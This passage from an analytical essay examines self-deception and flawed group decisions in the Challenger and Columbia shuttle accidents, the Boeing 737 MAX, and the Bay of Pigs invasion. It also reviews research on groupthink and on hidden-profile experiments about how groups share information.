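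The Thiokol group asked for five minutes alone and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president present, then said they had to make a management decision, and told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves, and Thiokol recommended launching.

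Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Thiokol could not. Boisjoly described the same reversal. It mattered so much because nobody could show whether the seals would hold or fail at 26°F, so whichever side had to prove its case would lose.

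The officials who could have stopped the countdown never heard about the argument. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, considered it settled at their level and did not report it to the shuttle program's managers. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known.

### The flights missing from the graph

During the call, someone pointed out that soot had also passed a ring in October 1985, on a flight at 75°F. Since seals had leaked on both a warm flight and a cold one, temperature did not seem to be the cause. The Presidential Commission found that managers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged seals. The seven such flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern.

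In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley explained the omission in a paper whose introduction appears in Cherry's *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching handout. People had left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights added nothing about the effect of temperature, but they contain much of the information. The figures below, from the Commission's records, cover the joints between booster segments, the kind that failed on Challenger, on the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered.

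| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 |

The middle and last columns together show that every cold flight had damage and that the three warm flights were exceptions. In the middle column alone, those three flights look like evidence against a temperature effect.

NASA had raised the leak-check pressure on these joints before all four cold flights, but the higher pressure alone probably doesn't explain the damage. Eleven of the warm flights had the same high-pressure check, and only two of those had damage.

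Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a statistical model to the 23 flights, using only data from before the accident. They estimated that at 31°F, roughly the temperature of the joint at launch, the chance of a catastrophic failure was at least 13 percent. If NASA had waited until it was 60°F, the estimate would have been at least 2 percent. The first figure is a long extrapolation, because no shuttle had flown below 53°F. It also implies that the launch had perhaps a seven in eight chance of success. A manager who expected Challenger to come back was therefore making a reasonable prediction, even though he badly underestimated the risk.

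The missing flights at first look like an honest error by both sides. Thiokol's engineers later said they did not have the ring temperatures for all the earlier flights. They argued from the stiffness of cold rubber and the jet-black grease they had found between the rings after the coldest flight.

The handling of the other evidence that night looks less innocent. Mulloy cited two tests at 30°F in which a ring had sealed, though they used a laboratory device instead of a real joint. Thiokol's measurements of cold rubber, which also came from a laboratory device, did not persuade him. Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern, which counted heavily against him. Nobody seems to have asked the other side to quantify the chance that the seals would hold.

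### Two estimates of the risk

NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers said roughly 1 in 100. Feynman noted that management's figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that with great care a modern rocket might fail slightly less often than once in 100 flights. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles.

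Engineers disagreed among themselves about the risk, so the division was not simply between engineers who saw the truth and managers who did not. Marshall's engineers estimated a 1 in 300 chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail, while the manufacturer's engineers, who also had an interest in a low number, estimated 1 in 10,000.

Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of its perfection to keep its funding, or its managers may have sincerely believed the figure because they were out of touch with their engineers. The first would be a lie or close to one, while the second could be ignorance or self-deception. Feynman plainly thought some self-deception was involved, since he wrote that officials "fooled themselves" into thinking they understood the erosion.

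He found the same habit in the certification of the main engines. NASA's original rule required sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. When turbine blades cracked, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the exact running time at which the earliest known cracks had appeared. Officials later argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke.

Feynman saw no gradual lowering of standards in the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each program as a suspicious customer would, and everyone took any error found at that stage very seriously. The programmers worked for the same agency under the same launch schedule, so the agency and its schedule do not by themselves explain why standards slipped for the boosters.

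### Why Vaughan rejects the knowing gamble

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) explains how competent people could have come to think that the joint was safe. Her best-known idea is the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused disaster. A flight comes back with a damaged ring. Engineers find a plausible cause and calculate how much damage the ring can take. Reviewers accept their limit, and the next flight returns safely. From then on, people compare new damage with the damage they last accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed none.

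Vaughan also stresses that the warnings looked different at the time. Flights with damage alternated with flights that had none. The cold in January 1985 seemed unlikely to recur soon, since Thiokol described it as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Once erosion was common, another eroded ring no longer seemed notable.

The second part of Vaughan's account is production pressure. NASA had promised Congress frequent flights on a tight budget. Vaughan writes that trading off cost, schedule and safety was "normal and non-deviant for managers and engineers alike." In her view, the pressure did not make managers weigh lives against the schedule.

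The third part is structural secrecy, the way division of labor and hierarchy keep information from the people who need it, without anyone hiding it. Thiokol's analysis of the cold flight filled 18 pages when Mulloy presented it at a mid-level review. At the top-level review, it was one chart that did not mention temperature. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, testified that the booster project did not classify erosion as an anomaly, so erosion never entered the log of anomalies that would have come to his office. Vaughan thinks the engineers' habit of accepting faults could not have lasted without this secrecy and the pressure to produce.

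She offers this account as an alternative to the "amoral calculator," sociologists' term for a manager who knows the danger, weighs it against the benefits and goes ahead. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes her view as one that needs no villains, because the people who approved the launch sincerely thought it was safe. The testimony supports her. The headquarters official who signed the 1983 waiver said that people in the program had thought the boosters were among its least worrisome parts. Even Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions. And a manager who expected the seals to fail would have had almost nothing to gain from launching a few hours or days earlier.

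Others see pressure and blameworthy choices. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer." *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, reports the Commission's view that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. These are very different charges, because managers who knew were gambling, while those who only should have known may have been negligent or self-deceived. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, at least saw that there was a choice and that blame might follow, since he said that night that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the motor's tested range.

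Vaughan's account explains the years from 1981 to 1985 very well, but the teleconference less well. NASA had justified one flight after another by saying that the damage was within its experience. On January 27, the engineers applied this standard and pointed out that 26°F was far outside that experience. The managers then dropped the standard. Vaughan's defenders can answer that NASA had always required hard data in its reviews, so Mulloy and Hardy were following custom when they rejected an argument without numbers. But that custom is supposed to make people show that a flight is safe, and here the managers used it to make the engineers show that the flight was unsafe.

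### Columbia as a second trial

NASA redesigned the joint after Challenger, and the boosters never failed again. On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and made a hole in its left wing. When Columbia reentered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered the wing through the hole, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

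The design requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, yet foam had come off the tank on most of the flights for which NASA had pictures. Repairing the damage had become routine maintenance. Three months before Columbia's last launch, a large piece from the same part of the tank had hit a booster. NASA assigned people to find the cause and kept flying in the meantime.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers who had seen film of the strike wanted military telescopes or satellites to photograph the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests, none of which produced an image. The chair of the mission management team stopped one inquiry to the Defense Department after finding no formal requirement behind it. She had also said at a meeting that little could be done about such damage during a flight. That claim came close to willful ignorance, because it gave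 managers a reason not to look. It was also less certain than it sounded, since NASA later determined for the board that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been very difficult but might have been feasible.

The board observed that engineers had again had to prove that a situation was unsafe. It judged that NASA's culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had. It therefore proposed an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and not responsible for schedules or program costs. This body would control the technical requirements, decide on every waiver and determine what counted as an anomaly. That last power would have mattered in 1985, when the project with the eroded rings itself decided that erosion was not an anomaly. The proposal resembles the arrangement Feynman had praised in the software group.

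The Columbia accident strengthens the case for Vaughan's account because the same pattern recurred with different managers and a different part of the shuttle. But it is not an independent confirmation, since Vaughan worked with the board and contributed to its report, and investigators examined NASA's treatment of foam only because a shuttle had been lost.

### Self-deception and concealment at Boeing

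Boeing gradually came to accept risks in the 737 MAX, much as NASA did with the O-rings, but the Boeing case also involved something closer to deceit. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing, in a hurry to match a new Airbus, modified its old 737 instead of designing a new plane, which also spared airlines expensive simulator training. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more control over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change was assessed and found acceptable.

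*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) says that Boeing cited the good performance of its MCAS flight-control software in a military tanker as sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX, although the MAX version had key differences that pilots did not hear about. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year.

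Concealment does not prove that Boeing knew the plane was dangerous, because someone can hide a system's expanded role to avoid a training requirement and still sincerely think the system is harmless. Boeing probably deceived itself about the danger and deliberately concealed the facts that would have let outsiders correct the mistake. At NASA, Marshall's managers also kept problems to themselves, but there is much less evidence that they meant to mislead anyone.

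### The four questions put to NASA

The evidence was less scattered than the idea of structural secrecy suggests. Aldrich and the launch director were poorly informed, but in August 1985 headquarters received a history of the erosion that the Presidential Commission considered detailed enough to require action before the next flight. People with the power to act on the evidence therefore had most of it. The link with temperature was harder to see, since nobody had put all the flights on one graph.

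Believing that the joint was safe helped NASA keep its launch schedule and funding, and helped Thiokol keep its customer satisfied. The wish to keep NASA's business also gave Thiokol a reason to fix the joint. Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the problem. But the benefits of a fix were years away, and grounding the shuttle would have hurt both organizations immediately.

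The best reason to call this self-deception is that NASA treated evidence unequally. It raised the limit of acceptable damage after safe flights, but when damage was worse than predicted, it came up with a new explanation and issued another waiver. PSNet, a US government website about patient safety, describes a culture of minimizing, explaining away or dismissing unwelcome test results in its 2005 summary of Vaughan's book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. NASA never made the opposite mistake with the joint, such as grounding the shuttle over harmless damage.

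The members believed different things. Marshall's managers probably thought the joint was safe enough, and they were the operative members in most of this history because their decisions determined whether the boosters flew. They fit the summative account of self-deception fairly well. The officials above them who had not heard of the cold-weather warning were misinformed about it. Boisjoly and Thompson were not deceived about the danger of a cold launch. Lund is the hardest to classify because he never said he had come to think the launch was safe, only that he could not prove it was unsafe. He may have given in without deceiving himself.

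## The Bay of Pigs and the theory of groupthink

NASA came to accept damaged seals over several years and across several organizations. The psychologist Irving Janis studied a smaller and quicker process, in which a dozen capable people in one room talk each other into a bad decision. His best-known example is the American-backed invasion of Cuba in April 1961. President John F. Kennedy asked afterwards how he and his advisers could have been so stupid. Janis wrote in *Groupthink* that stupidity was not the explanation, since the advisers were among the most talented people ever to serve an American president. He thought their wish to agree with one another had overridden their judgment.

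### The plan and what it assumed

The CIA prepared the invasion in 1960, under President Eisenhower. It trained about 1,000 Cuban exiles in Guatemala and planned to land them near the port of Trinidad to overthrow Fidel Castro. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, in February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the US armed services, gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success" if enough local people joined in during the first two days. The journalist Peter Wyden later reported that the general in charge of the evaluation had meant a chance of about three in ten, but the written evaluation did not include a number.

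Kennedy wanted to remove Castro in a way that no one could trace to the United States. On March 11 he rejected the Trinidad plan as too conspicuous. Four days later the CIA proposed the Bay of Pigs, a thinly populated swamp about 100 miles to the west. It had an airstrip, so the exiles' bombers could seem to be flying from inside Cuba. The Joint Chiefs called the new site feasible but worse than Trinidad, and warned that its remoteness might limit help from the population.

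The plan rested on several assumptions, most of which officials had reason to doubt beforehand. One was that Washington could deny its involvement. In February, Kennedy's assistant, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, had warned in *Memorandum From the Presidentʼs Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy* that people would blame the United States however well it disguised the operation. On April 11, the CIA official Tracy Barnes (1961) wrote in *Memorandum From C. Tracy Barnes* that reporters already knew so much that they would take anything short of a flat denial as confirmation.

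Another assumption was that the landing would set off revolts. A CIA paper of April 12 counted nearly 7,000 insurgents over whom the agency had some control, but described most of the groups as small and very poorly armed. The CIA had also stopped dropping supplies to them because it needed the planes elsewhere.

The exiles' bombers were supposed to destroy Castro's air force on the ground. Their first raid, on April 15, only partly succeeded. Kennedy then put off the second, planned for the morning of the landing, because Secretary of State Dean Rusk feared the political consequences. When the exiles landed on April 17, Castro's remaining planes sank two of their ships, along with much of their ammunition. American destroyers could not help because General Lyman Lemnitzer (1961), in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Lemnitzer)*, had ordered them to stay at least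 20 miles from the landing area so that the United States could plausibly deny taking part. The exiles had lost by April 19.

The most interesting failure concerns the fallback plan. At Trinidad, a beaten force could have retreated into the nearby Escambray mountains and fought on as guerrillas, which had made the plan more acceptable to Kennedy. On March 29 he asked whether the same was true at the Bay of Pigs. Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, told him that the whole force would have to be withdrawn. Yet the official inquiry, led by General Maxwell Taylor, found that the belief that the exiles could fight on as guerrillas had greatly influenced Kennedy and his senior officials. Kennedy had apparently kept relying on this option after Bissell's answer ruled it out. The inquiry was not disinterested, since its members included Kennedy's brother Robert and the CIA's director,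 Allen Dulles, but this finding does not flatter the president.

### How the doubters spoke, or did not

Kennedy knew his government was divided. In early February he asked whether the agencies had settled their differences over Cuba and said he wanted to hear about any that remained, according to a chronology reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation, an American nonprofit. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told him on February 8 that the CIA and the Defense Department were enthusiastic and the State Department much less so.

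On March 31, Rusk's deputy Chester Bowles (1961) told Rusk in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)* that he found the plan "profoundly disturbing." Rusk did not pass the memo on to Kennedy.

Others reached the president directly. On April 4 Kennedy brought Senator William Fulbright, a known opponent, to a meeting of the planners, and Fulbright spoke against the invasion. The State Department's summary describes all the other advisers present as supporters. But General David Gray's notes, written on May 9 after the defeat, record that Rusk also opposed it, while Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and others approved. According to the notes, Kennedy preferred to slip the exiles into Cuba in groups of 200 to 250, and a colonel working for the CIA answered that Castro would destroy such groups one by one. On April 6, Rusk told Kennedy that the plan was as good as anyone could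 devise.

Schlesinger's objections were the most detailed. In a memorandum of April 5, he told Kennedy that he opposed the landing, that the evidence for uprisings was inconclusive, and that a failing invasion could lead step by step to sending in the Marines. He weakened his case by concluding that the risks of going ahead only slightly outweighed those of calling it off. Five days later he advised Kennedy on how to present the invasion to the world, writing, "When lies must be told, they should be told by subordinate officials." In his 1965 memoir he reproached himself for having said so little in the meetings.

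### Janis's chain from cohesion to fiasco

Janis defined groupthink as a way of thinking in which members of a close group want unanimity more than they want to appraise their options realistically. In *Beyond Fiasco*, Aldag and Fuller (1993) present his theory as a sequence of causes.

Janis considered cohesion necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Faults in how the group works make groupthink more likely. The group may be cut off from outsiders, have a leader who pushes a preferred solution, lack methodical procedures or consist of people with similar backgrounds. The last condition is stress, which can come from an outside threat with little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or from recent failures and moral dilemmas that have shaken the members' confidence. Agreeing with one another relieves the stress, so members start to seek agreement for its own sake.

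Groupthink produces eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and hold stereotyped views of their opponents. They censor themselves, put pressure on dissenters and think that everyone agrees. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information. The group then considers few alternatives, searches for information poorly, does not reexamine its choice and makes no contingency plans, so its decision will probably turn out badly.

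The table lists the main symptoms of groupthink alongside the events of 1961. The middle column draws partly on Schlesinger's memoir, one of Janis's main sources.

| Symptom | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Invulnerability | Kennedy's circle had enjoyed a long run of luck and expected more | Kennedy kept the right to cancel until 24 hours before the landing |
| Explaining away warnings | Officials relied on the guerrilla fallback after Bissell had ruled it out | Kennedy repeatedly sent the plan back for revision |
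| Stereotyped enemy | Planners underrated Castro's pilots and militia | Bissell argued for haste because Castro was growing stronger |
| Self-censorship | Schlesinger said little in meetings | He wrote to Kennedy that he was against the landing |
| Pressure on dissenters | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to stop pushing his objections | The president invited Fulbright |
| Mindguards | Rusk kept Bowles's memo to himself | Kennedy heard similar objections from others |

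The last column contains more than a reader of Janis would expect. Kennedy is also a rather poor example of a directive leader, since he asked to hear disagreements and did not get the small landings he wanted. Janis complained that Kennedy let the CIA's planners dominate the meetings and rebut each criticism as it came up. The evidence for the final stage of the chain is better. In May 1961, Taylor's group told Kennedy that there had been no formal review after March 1960 of whether such an operation was necessary, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1961).

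### Experiments on friends, strangers and bossy leaders

The theory of groupthink was drawn from a handful of disasters, so it needs testing on other evidence. In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser (1998) found eleven laboratory studies, most of which varied cohesion, leadership or both.

In a 1977 experiment by Flowers, students played school administrators deciding what to do about an aging teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers. Flowers trained the leaders either to press for their own solution or to encourage discussion. Each member held some facts that the others lacked, so she could count how many were mentioned. Groups whose leaders encouraged discussion suggested more solutions and used more facts, but whether the members were friends made no difference.

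Leana (1985) asked groups to decide the order in which a company should lay off six employees. When the leader pushed a solution early, members discussed fewer alternatives and tended to go along with it, though they privately agreed with their group's solution less than members of other groups did. Contrary to Janis's theory, people held back more information in groups that had not worked together before, perhaps because it is easier to contradict a colleague than a stranger.

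A few results support Janis's view of cohesion. Courtright (1978) told some students that they would get on well with their group and others that they probably would not like it. He also told some groups to cooperate because time was short. Groups that were told both to expect to get on well and to cooperate voiced the least disagreement. Turner and colleagues (1992) warned some groups that a video of a poor performance would be shown in training classes. Cohesive groups made poor decisions under this threat, but better ones if they had an excuse ready in case they failed. However, groups with neither cohesion nor a threat also made poor decisions. Mullen and colleagues (1994) combined nine studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though cohesion may worsen decisions in large groups held together by members' liking for one another.

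None of this quite refutes Janis. Aldag and Fuller point out that the experimenters used only students, who were making hypothetical or simulated decisions. Spending an hour with friends in a laboratory is very different from serving a president. The result on leadership is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a leader who shuts off discussion will almost by definition leave the group with fewer alternatives. The count of facts in Flowers's experiment is less circular, because a leader can favor one solution and still let people say what they know, though the leaders in her experiment apparently didn't let them.

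### The historical cases again

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the theory in 1979 by analyzing public statements by the main decision makers in five crises, three of which Janis had blamed on groupthink. Speakers in those three described the issues more simplistically and praised their own side more than speakers in the other two. Janis's theory also predicted that they would speak more harshly of their opponents, but they did not. Public statements are doubtful evidence of what people thought, however, since a government defending a war has good reason to simplify.

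In 1992, Tetlock and colleagues used historians' accounts to compare ten decisions with model patterns of good and bad group process. They agreed with Janis about which of his seven cases involved groupthink. They found that faulty structure or procedure was strongly linked to the pursuit of agreement, while cohesion and stressful circumstances were only weakly linked to it. McCauley had reached a similar conclusion in 1989. He split the 1962 Cuban missile crisis into two decisions, which gave him eight to compare. All eight groups were cohesive and under threat, including the two that decided well, so neither condition could explain why those two did better.

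The historians in these studies already knew how each decision had turned out. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who learn of a bad outcome infer a bad process, which is hindsight bias again. In a study of the Challenger launch, for example, Esser and Lindoerfer coded 88 statements in the Presidential Commission's report and found twice as many that fit groupthink as contradicted it. But they had no comparison group, and admitted that any theory of poor decision making might have fit the defects equally well.

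Aldag and Fuller concluded that the full model had little support. No study had tested all of it, and none had produced results that all agreed with it. Five years later, Esser thought it was too early to judge the model. In *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, Rose (2011) still found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of its 24 variables.

In 2005, the psychologist Robert Baron tried to explain these mixed results by arguing that the symptoms are real but common. In his view, ordinary groups suppress dissent and drift toward one-sided views without being especially close, stressed or isolated, as long as their members identify with the group, share some norms and feel unsure of their own judgment. If Baron is right, experimenters failed to produce groupthink by adding cohesion because their comparison groups already showed the symptoms. The symptoms would then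 explain much less about any particular disaster, since groups that decide well must often have them too.

Research has supported only part of Janis's theory, and not the central role it gave to cohesion. Groups consider fewer facts and options when a leader pushes a solution, and probably also when they lack a methodical procedure. Bad procedure seems to matter outside the laboratory as well. In a 1987 study, Janis and two colleagues examined 19 international crises and found that decisions with more procedural defects had worse results for the United States.

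### Kennedy's politics

In 1998, Roderick Kramer, a psychologist at Stanford's business school, re-examined the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam using declassified records, oral histories and memoirs that Janis did not have. He concluded that Janis had overstated the role of group dynamics. In his view, Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences, and especially wanted to avoid losses that would damage their reputations.

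The documents of 1961 give Kramer a good deal of support. Kennedy moved the landing to a worse site because it was less conspicuous, and he put off the second air strike for a similar reason. If he had canceled the invasion, he would have had to disband the exiles, and critics could have accused him of wasting the last good chance to remove Castro. Schlesinger listed the same consequences and said they weighed heavily with him.

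A defender of Janis can answer that politics explains why Kennedy wanted the invasion to work, but not why he thought it would. A humiliating defeat was the worst political outcome, so even a president who cared only about his reputation had good reason to find out whether the exiles could escape into the mountains, and his advisers had good reason to remind him that they could not. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) keeps a group explanation but replaces Janis's mechanism with a "runaway norm" that escalates within the group. In *Decision-Making during Crisis*, a thesis on three of Kennedy's crises, Beckner found poorer decision processes where there was more groupthink. This supports Janis only a little, because many signs of groupthink are also signs of a poor decision process.

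The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Kramer identifies what Kennedy wanted, and Janis describes a setting in which few people would challenge him for believing what he wanted to believe.

### Whether this was self-deception

Most of the important evidence had reached Kennedy. He had Bissell's answer about the fallback, Schlesinger's doubts about an uprising and the Joint Chiefs' preference for Trinidad. But he lacked a clear statement of the military odds. Taylor's inquiry found that the Joint Chiefs had seemed to approve the final plan despite their reservations.

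Kennedy gave good news more weight than bad, but only on some subjects. He took warnings about political exposure very seriously and changed the plan several times because of them, but doubts about whether the exiles could win had much less effect. On April 13, Jack Hawkins, the Marine colonel who had helped prepare the brigade, sent a telegram expressing complete confidence in it, which largely settled Kennedy's remaining doubts. Hawkins was one of the least independent judges available, and Kennedy probably would not have canceled the invasion on the word of someone with an equal stake in its failure.

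The members' beliefs differed, which complicates Janis's account, because he seems to have thought that members of such groups come to believe what they say. McCauley reanalyzed the Bay of Pigs decision and found instead that it involved compliance, meaning that people agreed in public without being convinced. Schlesinger fits that description, and Rusk may too. Dulles may have been gambling, since he wrote in notes found after his death that he had expected Kennedy to authorize whatever the operation needed once it was in trouble. Kennedy is the best candidate for self-deception, at least about the fallback, and as president he was the most important operative member.

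Groupthink meets the definition of self-deception when members sincerely adopt a false belief because their wish to agree has skewed how they handle the evidence. This motive is unusual, since someone who wants harmony need not care whether the belief is true, but the definition requires only that a desire distort the handling of evidence. Members who go along without believing are not deceived, and whether the group is deceived depends on how the dispute over joint acceptance is resolved. Some groupthink leads only to a hasty choice, without any false belief.

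### The devil's advocate

To prevent groupthink, Janis suggested that leaders keep their preferences to themselves at first, invite outside experts to challenge the group, split it into subgroups, and hold a second meeting after a provisional decision. His most famous suggestion was to appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the favored plan. Kennedy did something similar during the missile crisis, when he asked his brother and his aide Theodore Sorensen to question everything.

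The role of devil's advocate can also make dissent ineffective. Under Johnson, Undersecretary of State George Ball sincerely opposed the escalation in Vietnam. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, wrote in 1968 that Johnson's circle encouraged Ball to become its official devil's advocate. As the war continued, Ball could feel that he had done his duty, and the others could feel that they had heard the other side.

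The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested the difference between real dissent and an assigned devil's advocate in two studies published in 2001. In one, a person who really disagreed with the group led the others to produce more and better solutions than any of three versions of a devil's advocate did. In the other, people who had faced a devil's advocate tended to think up further arguments for what they already believed. A likely reason is that nobody can persuade someone playing a role to change sides, so there is little point in working out why that person disagrees.

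An assigned critic may still be better than none. In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with expert advice alone. But even sincere dissent helps only if the group considers it. Fulbright opposed the invasion and told the whole group so on April 4. According to Schlesinger's memoir, Kennedy then asked the others around the table for their verdicts without first having them discuss what Fulbright had said.

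## Experiments on how groups share information

At the Bay of Pigs, some useful evidence was not shared beyond the people who had it. Experimenters can study how this happens without the distortion of hindsight by deciding beforehand which answer is right and who gets which facts. Since the 1980s, psychologists have done this with a task called a hidden profile, in which a group can identify the best option only by pooling facts that individual members hold alone.

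### How a group can hold the answer and miss it

Suppose three managers must choose between two suppliers, A and B. A has six merits, and each manager knows a different two of them. B has three merits, and everyone knows all three. All the merits are equally important.

| | Merits of A known | Merits of B known | Better supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | 2 | 3 | B |
| Manager 2 | 2 | 3 | B |
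| Manager 3 | 2 | 3 | B |
| All three together | 6 | 3 | A |

If the managers vote before talking, they choose B unanimously, though the pooled facts favor A by six to three. Each vote is reasonable, since B is better on the facts that each manager has. Discussion should easily correct the mistake. The managers have nothing new to tell one another about B, and anyone who hears two new merits of A should switch, because the count is then four to three in A's favor.

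### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether discussion leads group members to share information that only some of them have. Students at Miami University in Ohio met in groups of four to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile contained 16 facts, such as hobbies, grades and views on dormitory visiting hours, which other students had rated in advance. Candidate A had eight positive facts, four neutral and four negative. B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative, so A was the best candidate by those ratings.

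In one condition, every member read all the facts. In the other two conditions, each member read only ten facts about each candidate, though the four members together had the complete profiles. Each member read a different pair of A's eight positive facts but all four of his negative ones. In the "consensus" condition, everyone also read all four of B's positive facts and only one of his negative ones, which made B look best. In the "conflict" condition, half of each group read a flattering description of B and the other half read one of C. Stasser and Titus warned all the students that other members might have facts they lacked. They also collected the descriptions before the discussion, so the students had to rely on memory.

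| Condition | Members who preferred A beforehand | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone read everything | 67% | 83% of 18 |
| Partial facts, favoring B | 25% | 24% of 21 |
| Partial facts, favoring B or C | 21% | 12% of 17 |

Discussion mostly strengthened the opinions members already held. In the consensus condition, support for B rose from 61 percent of members to 75 percent. Only seven groups with partial facts chose A, and each included at least two people who had preferred him before the discussion.

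The students also wrote down what they remembered before and after the discussion. Afterward, those with partial facts remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already read. They did not remember significantly more of his bad points, which the others could have told them.

### Why groups talk about what everyone knows

The simplest explanation needs hardly any psychology. The more people know a fact, the more chances there are that somebody will mention it. If each person who holds a fact mentions it with probability *p*, independently of the others, then a fact with *n* holders comes up with probability

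1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.3, a fact that three people hold comes up about 66 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a fact that only one person holds. In the supplier example, the managers would mention on average 1.8 of A's six merits and 2.0 of B's three, so B would sound slightly better.

But the managers also remember what they knew before the discussion. A manager who simply counted merits afterward would prefer A about 35 percent of the time, see a tie 41 percent and still prefer B only 24 percent. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that biased sampling alone would not produce failures as frequent as those Stasser and Titus found, so something else seems to hold people to their first choice.

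People may trust a fact more when others can confirm it. The National Communication Association, an American scholarly society, says that a speaker who mentions a fact nobody else has heard may therefore get a cool response and drop it. Members who mention facts that everyone knows come across as more competent.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people fail to correct for repetition, so a merit of B mentioned three times may count for more than a merit of A mentioned once.

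Groups may also spend the discussion negotiating over preferences instead of collecting facts. In the experiments in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010), people were less likely to find the best option if they learned at the start what the other members preferred. These results are evidence against procedures like Kennedy's poll of his advisers after Fulbright spoke.

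### Missing the answer with every fact in hand

All these explanations attribute the problem to the discussion. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, tested people without a group discussion. Each participant read partial information about some job candidates, then read the record of an invented discussion in which the speakers mentioned every fact and reached no decision. Most people whose first information had been misleading still chose the wrong candidate. They rated facts that supported their first choice as better evidence than facts that went against it, and those ratings accounted for their reluctance to switch.

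The invented discussion still had some features of a real one, including speakers who confirmed what others said. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) removed those features too. Students had to pick the best of three applicants for a professorship, using three lists that together contained every fact. Some read one list and wrote down a preference before receiving the other two, and only 25 percent of them chose the best applicant. Among students who received all three lists at once and did not state a preference first, 78 percent chose correctly.

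Repetition cannot explain that difference, because both groups of students read the same lists, on which the common facts appeared more than once. Another group read a single list without repetitions, and 87 percent of them were right, not significantly more than 78 percent.

Faulmüller and colleagues also ran the task with real groups of three, and only one group in 15 found the best applicant. They estimated that almost half of all groups would fail even if their members shared every fact. Each condition had fewer than 20 people or groups, so that estimate is rough. But the difference between 25 and 78 percent is large, and it shows that giving decision-makers all the facts may not be enough if they have already made up their minds.

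People may defend their first choice without meaning to. According to Faulmüller and colleagues, people may examine a fact more closely when it clashes with what they already think, and so find more weaknesses in it than in a fact they agree with.

### How far the results extend

In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies. They found that groups were eight times less likely to choose the best option when the facts were divided among members than when everyone had all of them, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and colleagues, 2024). Larger groups tended to talk for longer and spend more of the discussion on common facts. The sampling formula predicts this greater focus on common facts. If *p* is 0.3, a fact that six people hold comes up 88 percent of the time,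 while a fact that one person holds still comes up only 30 percent of the time.

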